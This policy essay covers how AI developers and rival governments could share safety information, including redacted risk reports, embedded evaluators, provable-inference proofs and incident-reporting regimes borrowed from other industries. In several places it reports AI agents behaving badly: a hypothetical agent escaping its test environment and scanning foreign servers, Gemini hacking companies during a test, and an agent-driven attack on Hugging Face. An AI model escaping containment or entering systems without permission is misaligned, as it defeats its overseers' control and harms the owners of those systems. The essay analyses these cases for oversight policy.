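A rival that sees only a summary has to rely on the person who wrote it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would greatly speed up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two was plausible.

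The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. METR read both versions and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign government that read only Anthropic's summary could have missed how close the decision was.

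Redaction has a similar drawback. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reading internal data on models, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

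METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

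Earlier reviews lost less information to confidentiality. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed a February 2026 Anthropic report, drew on a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is most likely due to the subject matter. A company can discuss whether its agents misbehave without helping competitors much, but evidence about what speeds up its research comes close to describing its competitive advantage.

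Delaying publication works better for information that goes out of date. American testers put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about four months behind Anthropic in hacking ability. If that gap is typical, a hacking score is much less useful to a Chinese developer after four months. METR's review of the July 15 models came out on November 5, nearly four months later, though there is no evidence that METR waited for this reason. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "publication and responsible disclosure periods" among the company's rules for outside assessors.

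However, a rival learns little about the present from a delayed disclosure. An official who fears what a laboratory is training in November won't be much reassured by a report on what it was training in July. Delay is also a poor choice when disclosing incidents, since other governments may need to defend themselves immediately.

### Outside evaluators

In the fall of 2026 American developers began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Like the missile sensor, these evaluators have access to secret material but give outsiders only the result. The arrangement also covers models that a foreign government can't test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

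| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with restricted access | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models including at least one unreleased | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |

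EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms of METR's access, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports the lack of a veto. Apollo set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides which requests for more access to grant. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

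For foreign governments, the rule on internal models is a serious weakness in the disclosures. If Transluce found an internal model as dangerous as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the board committee but not publish the result. A clean report on the released models would therefore give a rival no reassurance about the internal ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged on September 12 to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the November agreements don't meet that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

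Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

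The second point is hard to answer because the arrangement is voluntary. The first matters less because METR later published a conclusion about the early-warning threshold that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Willingness to embarrass the company is probably the best public evidence of a reviewer's independence. But a Chinese official could accept all of this and still see METR as a Californian nonprofit vouching for a Californian company.

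Spending on embedded evaluation will make the question harder. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

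Evaluators from a neutral country, or a mixed team acceptable to both governments, would be more convincing to a rival but harder for a developer to accept. Anyone with an employee's access is a target for spies, and the developer would have to trust people whose government it didn't choose. A developer could first let such a team check one narrow claim, such as that a named model had passed a particular test, before letting the team read research plans.

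### Proving a claim without showing the data

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a person, at least for some claims. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve that applies this to an AI model's answers, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It works in three steps:

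1. The developer publishes a commitment to a model, which acts like a sealed fingerprint of its weights.
2. When the model answers a question, the developer's computers also produce a proof that the committed model generated the answer.
3. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

Suppose evaluators found that a model refused to help with weapons. The developer could later prove that customers were getting answers from that same model, not a more dangerous one. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers obey rules on the pace of AI development.

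*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for the proofs. A popular service therefore could not prove every answer, but an inspector could choose answers at random to be proved. Proving one in 1,000 would add roughly 7 to 10 percent to the cost of running the model. If a developer secretly swapped the model in 1 percent of answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one swap.

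The proof shows only where an answer came from, not that the model is safe or that the developer has no other model. It is of almost no use to a rival worried about a secret laboratory. It would be much more useful alongside an evaluation that the rival already believed.

Each side must also trust the software. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* says that a state helping to develop a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and later pretend to comply. Anthropic has published its tool's code, so Chinese experts can look for a backdoor. They would still be wise to build their own checker, because Anthropic wrote the tool.

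### Is safety information harmless to share?

One objection is that this caution is unnecessary because safety information mostly helps people make AI safer. The objection is strong, since procedures for halting a release, ways of testing whether a model lies, and accounts of near misses would help a rival avoid accidents that could also harm the discloser. American companies already publish hundreds of pages of such material.

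The objection fails for dangerous capabilities, because a warning that a model can do something dangerous is also a claim that it can do something difficult. Britain's test results on Mythos showed defenders what to prepare for, but they also showed competing developers that a model could complete the whole simulated attack and how well their own models would have to perform to match it. Those developers still didn't know how Anthropic had done it, but they could invest in similar work with less fear of wasting money.

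Safety information is even harder to separate from competitive information when the evidence is about faster research. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica. To a safety official, this is a sign that the company might be losing the time it needs to check each model, but a competitor can use it to decide where to spend. No redaction can keep the safety warning and remove the competitive information, because both come from the same number.

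Developers have a motive to exaggerate the danger of sharing, since they can use the same argument to justify withholding embarrassing results. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible for most research data, but a reader can't check it. The useful question for an evaluator is whether the removed passages would have changed the conclusion, and METR had the right to answer it.

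### When a disclosure alarms

An honest disclosure can also make a rival more afraid. AP (2026) turned METR's findings into a story about Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the findings had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He added that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. On the same day, METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that was less newsworthy.

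A Chinese official could reasonably react as these readers did. Beijing might hurry if it heard that an American company had doubled its pace, which would make both countries less safe even if the report was true. News that a company had lost control of its agents might frighten Beijing, but it could also lead Chinese developers to check whether their own agents do the same thing. A developer that wants to reassure a rival has better reason to volunteer failures of control than measures of speed.

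Disclosing weakness can also worry allies. Between the world wars, British officials opposed arms inspections partly because these would expose how low Britain's military stocks had fallen. They feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Similarly, if an American developer admitted that its monitoring had failed, an allied government might stop using its models, while the rival it hoped to reassure might pay little attention.

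Refusing to disclose can also alarm a rival, as Iraq discovered. The rival may assume that a redacted page hides the worst thing it can imagine. Explaining each redaction helps, and METR's table of missing evidence is a good example of how to do it. But a Chinese official who reads that Anthropic removed evidence because it could speed up other developers also learns that the evidence is worth stealing.

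## Which sharing arrangements from other fields could work for AI?

Governments already exchange confidential reports about medicines, stock trading, aircraft, nuclear plants and biological research. Several of these arrangements include the United States, China and Russia.

| Arrangement | Who files | Who reads | What protects the filer | Participation and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines agreement between the EU and the US | Drug companies file with each regulator, and the regulators exchange material | The other side's officials | Written promises of secrecy | In force since 2003 |
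| Securities regulators' memorandum | A regulator, when a foreign one asks | The regulator that asked | Limits on how the reader may use it | About 130 authorities; 56 requests in 2003, more than 3,000 a year by 2015 |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics | NASA, then anyone once NASA has removed the names | Anonymity, and no penalty for most honest mistakes | About 100,000 reports a year |
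| International reporting system for nuclear power plants | A national coordinator, usually at the regulator | Regulators and operators in the other member countries | Restricted circulation | More than 30 countries; roughly 80 reports a year |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Governments | All member states, and the public if the filer agrees | The right to keep a return from the public | Roughly 100 of nearly 190 states a year |

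### Medicines: sending the whole file

A company that wants to sell a new drug in both Europe and the United States applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each agency then has a file on the same drug and must by law judge it. Before the FDA can send EMA confidential material, EMA must show in writing that it can legally keep the material secret and promise not to release it without permission. The FDA also needs either the company's consent or a public health reason.

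For years the FDA had to remove trade secrets, such as how a factory makes a drug, from the inspection reports it shared with foreign regulators, unless the company agreed to share them. Congress loosened that rule in 2012, and a new commitment in 2017 let the FDA give European regulators complete reports.

The two sides tested each other before relying on each other's work. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectors separately, accepting eight countries in 2017 and all 28 by 2019. Drug companies benefited by hosting fewer duplicate inspections. The agencies reached the same decision on more than 90 percent of 107 applications from 2014 to 2016, according to a joint study. Their exchanges may have helped, but two competent agencies reading similar evidence would often agree anyway.

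China's drug regulator is outside this arrangement, but since 2017 it has belonged to the international body that sets common technical rules for medicines, including the definition of a "serious" side effect. American and Chinese officials can therefore use the term in the same way without seeing each other's files. AI regulators, even in allied countries, don't yet have a common definition of a serious incident.

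Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act would allow a similar arrangement for AI. The main thing missing is an American agency with the same job as the AI Office. Developers might support one if it spared them a second round of tests.

### Securities: answering a foreign request

People can trade in one country on secrets from another, so securities regulators often need records they have no power to demand. In 2002 their international organization, IOSCO, adopted a memorandum on helping each other. It isn't legally binding, but it works in a fixed way:

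1. A regulator applies to join, and other members check that its laws let it obtain bank, brokerage and ownership records and send them abroad.
2. If the Brazilian regulator, for example, suspects that someone traded illegally through an American broker, it sends the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the facts and the Brazilian law at issue.
3. The SEC uses its own powers to get the records. It can't refuse merely because the conduct would have been legal in the United States.
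4. Brazil may use the records to enforce the law it named, and must otherwise keep them confidential.

The third step would matter for AI because California and the EU define incidents differently. Under a similar rule, California couldn't reject a European request just because an event fell below the state's own threshold.

Securities regulators help each other because they expect to need help themselves. IOSCO also gave its members until 2013 to sign its information-sharing agreement, then put growing pressure on those that hadn't. Companies under investigation get no leniency, which is acceptable because the system doesn't rely on them to volunteer information.

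The American and Chinese securities regulators have both signed the memorandum, so the SEC can send China requests, but a member can refuse a request that would harm its national interest. In the early 2010s, the SEC complained that China had given it no meaningful help in obtaining auditors' papers on Chinese companies listed in the United States.

A system of requests is also no use to a government that doesn't know it has a problem. In the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email, Australia could not have asked about the break-in to its Medicare portal.

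### Aviation and nuclear power: learning from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A year later NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. A pilot who files within ten days normally escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation, though the FAA can still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions before they remove the names, and they send an alert if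 the danger is urgent.

NASA's program is one of many. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different groups of workers. They also cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of those reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had also filed. An AI system that took reports only from developers would lack this cross-check.

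Aviation has a separate rule for accidents that involve several countries, and it applies to rivals too. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country. Those countries can send representatives to the investigation, which aims to prevent accidents, not assign blame. After a Boeing 737 crashed in China in March 2022, American investigators helped recover data from its recorders. But China missed the one-year target for publishing a final report, so the rule was more effective at giving Americans access to the investigation than at getting the findings published.

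In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the nuclear accident at Chernobyl for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. In response, governments adopted a convention five months later that requires a state to notify others immediately if an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The United States, Russia and China have all joined.

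Countries report instructive events at nuclear power plants, such as near misses, through a different system, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency. The reports describe causes and remedies, and only people inside the participating organizations can read them. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA has separate systems for research reactors and fuel facilities.

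Both industries largely separate reporting meant for learning from punishment. The EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and helps decide on fines, so it has the same difficulty the FAA had in 1975.

### Biological weapons: a yearly return

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Instead, since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly reports, due on April 15, about the previous year. The reports cover high-security laboratories, programs to defend against biological weapons, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programs and vaccine factories.

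Each government decides whether to make its return public. The United States has published its own since 2010, but only about a third of the returns are public. Letting governments choose makes it easier for cautious states to take part. All members have promised to send returns, and participation has risen from a few dozen states a year in the 1990s, but almost half still send nothing.

Nobody checks the returns. The convention's secretariat, which had three employees for most of its existence, collects and distributes them but does not judge them. The Soviet Union took part from the beginning while secretly running a huge biological weapons program. A return can still help a suspicious government. If satellite images later show a laboratory that the return left out, the government has good reason to ask questions.

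Governments would write a similar AI return, so it could describe their own military AI programs and who must approve the use of a model in a weapon, which company filings leave out. Governments could also lie in it, as the Soviet Union did. Such a return would be a low-effort way for Washington and Beijing to start talking, but it would not give either government a good reason to be less cautious.

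### Singapore's pilot

On October 28, 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore proposed an international pilot for AI incident reports at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participants would first agree on incident categories and what to record, then look for a secure way to exchange reports, and later decide whether to build something larger.

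Wong compared the idea to aviation, and it has two of aviation's strengths. It would cover near misses and take reports from governments, businesses and other AI users, who see failures that developers may not. Hugging Face could have filed a report on the July attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that the pilot would be voluntary and would respect commercial and security concerns. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. The pilot needs a rule on punishment, because a hospital that reported a dangerous failure of its AI system might otherwise be giving evidence to its regulator or to patients' lawyers.

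Singapore wants countries with very different laws to take part. A month before the meeting, its minister Tan Kiat How argued that such countries could still agree on testing and incident reporting and so avoid reckless competition (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The medicines example suggests that they could agree on definitions, since China and the United States already share definitions in that field, but it gives less reason to expect the two countries to exchange reports.

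### What counts as an incident?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has also proposed a voluntary reporting hub modeled on NASA's. It would use the OECD's definitions of AI "incidents" and "hazards", which cover both actual harm and situations likely to cause it. Developers could report a model's dangerous ability before anyone misused it.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before deploying a model, explaining why it is safe enough. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would be an incident. If a developer had claimed that its agents couldn't leave their test environment, a single escape would count even if it did no damage. But a developer could reduce what it had to report by making fewer or vaguer claims, so somebody would have to review the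 document first. Two developers could also have different reporting duties after identical events, which would make it harder for governments to compare reports.

A short common list of events would probably work better for sharing between countries. It could start with an agent leaving its test environment, a model entering someone else's system without permission, and the theft of model weights. Officials can recognize these events without first agreeing on how catastrophic they might have been.

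### Near misses and independent investigation

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18, 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their owners, and fix what went wrong. They would share lessons with the rest of the industry, and regulators would try out "safe harbor" rules that protect companies that report early and candidly.

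Aircraft carry registration marks and flight recorders, and in the United States a safety board separate from the FAA and the airlines investigates crashes. An AI agent has neither a mark nor a recorder unless its developer adds them, so an investigator who arrives late may find nothing to study. An independent investigation would also have prevented OpenAI from deciding which parts of the Hugging Face attack outsiders could examine.

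The safe harbor is harder to copy. NASA can promise pilots protection because the FAA has agreed to honor it, but a promise from California wouldn't bind the European Commission or a court in Japan. A developer that reported candidly to California could still face a fine from the Commission if the report reached it. Any sharing agreement would therefore need a clause, like the securities regulators' limits on use, to stop a recipient from using a voluntary report to punish the company that wrote it. The recipient could still investigate with evidence it gathered itself.

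GovAI concentrates on what happens inside a state or the EU, and its plan would do more to improve the information available to regulators than the way they share it. That is probably the right thing to improve first, because regulators can't exchange reports on near misses that they never receive.

### Britain's gap

Britain, for example, has expertise but little to exchange. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to access models or halt their release. It notes that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents.

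If AI regulators copied the securities memorandum, Britain wouldn't qualify to join, since it couldn't compel a developer to produce records for a foreign partner. Mandatory reporting and a regulator with legal powers would fix that and also make Britain a clearer candidate to receive European filings.

The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, so a deal there would include the main rivals from the start. It would also need the consent of the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

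### The UN's call

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He made the call in Barbados on November 23, 2026, and said openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

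The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common ways to evaluate and verify risks. The comparison is fair, but these fields needed more than accountability. For example, pilots reported their mistakes because the government agreed not to punish most of them.

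After the Chernobyl disaster spread radiation over much of Europe, governments agreed on a warning rule in well under a year. The rule required only a warning, not the disclosure of secret designs. A similarly narrow UN agreement on AI could plausibly be reached as quickly, but one that tried to settle testing, oversight and incident reports together would probably take much longer.

### A near miss, followed through each rule

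Suppose that on Monday, May 3, 2027, a developer in California is testing an unreleased AI agent's hacking skills. The agent discovers an unknown flaw in a brand of backup software, escapes its test environment and lists servers it could break into in Japan, Brazil and China. An engineer stops it before it connects to any of them.

Under the laws in force in December 2026, the developer might not have to tell anyone about a near miss like this. In this hypothetical, however, Congress has created an AI regulator, and developers must report near misses to it.

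Under the medicines rule, the developer files a full report, and the American regulator sends it to Japan within days under a confidentiality arrangement. Japanese officials learn how the agent escaped and which software to fix. Brazil gets the report only if it has an AI regulator and has signed its own arrangement, and China does not get it.

Under the securities rule, all three governments may ask for the agent's logs, but none does, because the agent never accessed their servers and left no trace there. The American regulator could volunteer the information, as the securities memorandum encourages members to do. If the press reported the incident and China then asked for the logs, the United States could refuse on grounds of national interest.

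Under the aviation and nuclear rule, the engineer has until May 13 to report to a body that can't punish anyone. Its staff immediately tell the software's maker about the flaw. When a fix is ready, they send the same account to all three countries, without the developer's name. A literal copy of the nuclear convention would add nothing, because the agent was stopped before any harm crossed a border. To be useful, the AI version would have to cover dangers that remain after the agent has stopped, such as a flaw that others could still find.

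Under the biological weapons rule, the US government mentions the event in its return for 2027, which is due on April 15, 2028, more than 11 months after the engineer stopped the agent. Japan, Brazil and China can all read the return.

| Rule modeled on | Japan | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Full report within days | Nothing without an arrangement | Nothing |
| Securities | Logs if it asks | Logs if it asks | Logs if it asks and Washington agrees |
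| Aviation and nuclear power | Anonymous account once a fix exists | The same | The same |
| Biological weapons | A short entry by April 2028 | The same | The same |

No single rule gives all three countries what they need. The servers' owners need a quick warning wherever they are, but the full report should go only to governments that can protect it. The best design would therefore combine a duty to warn every affected country, as in nuclear safety, with sharing among trusted regulators, as in medicines regulation.

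The warning would show every spy agency where to look for the flaw, even if it only advised people to disconnect a particular product from the internet and didn't explain how to break into it. The American regulator would have to weigh that risk against the chance that another agent, or a criminal, finds the same flaw before the fix is ready. Waiting would make sense if the maker could fix it in two days, but if the fix would take two months, the regulator should probably warn all three countries first.

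### Are there too few developers for this to work?

On one view, AI companies lack the anonymity and common interest that lead pilots and airlines to report safety problems. Aviation's system receives so many reports that an individual pilot is hard to identify. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an agent's unusual method might identify the company even without its name. Airlines also all suffer when passengers become afraid of flying, whereas an AI developer might gain customers when a rival is embarrassed.

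Google's recent conduct gives the objection some support. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. They also note that the main American computer crime law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts by itself. A company that doesn't expect a penalty for this reason would gain little from a safe harbor.

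Nuclear power offers the best model for AI, because it has few operators and its reports don't depend on anonymity. Foreign regulators can learn which plant had a problem from reports that the public can't read. Operators also have good reason to care about one another's mistakes, since an accident in one country can close plants in another. Germany permanently shut eight reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The political scientist Joseph Rees called American nuclear operators "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book on how they began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident.

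AI developers are likewise becoming exposed to the consequences of one another's incidents. OpenAI's incidents led California to consider wider reporting duties for all large developers. Fischer and Presta report that six competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to controls and audits. Anonymity could also protect individual engineers, because there are thousands of them, even where it can't hide their employer.

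The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on competition. Most American nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so a utility in Illinois lost no customers by explaining a faulty valve to one in Georgia. An AI developer that explains how its agent escaped may reveal its training methods to companies that want the same customers. Developers will therefore probably volunteer more about their safeguards than about the abilities that defeated them. Regulators will need a legal duty to disclose in order to obtain the rest, and companies will value a safe harbor more once there is a penalty to avoid.
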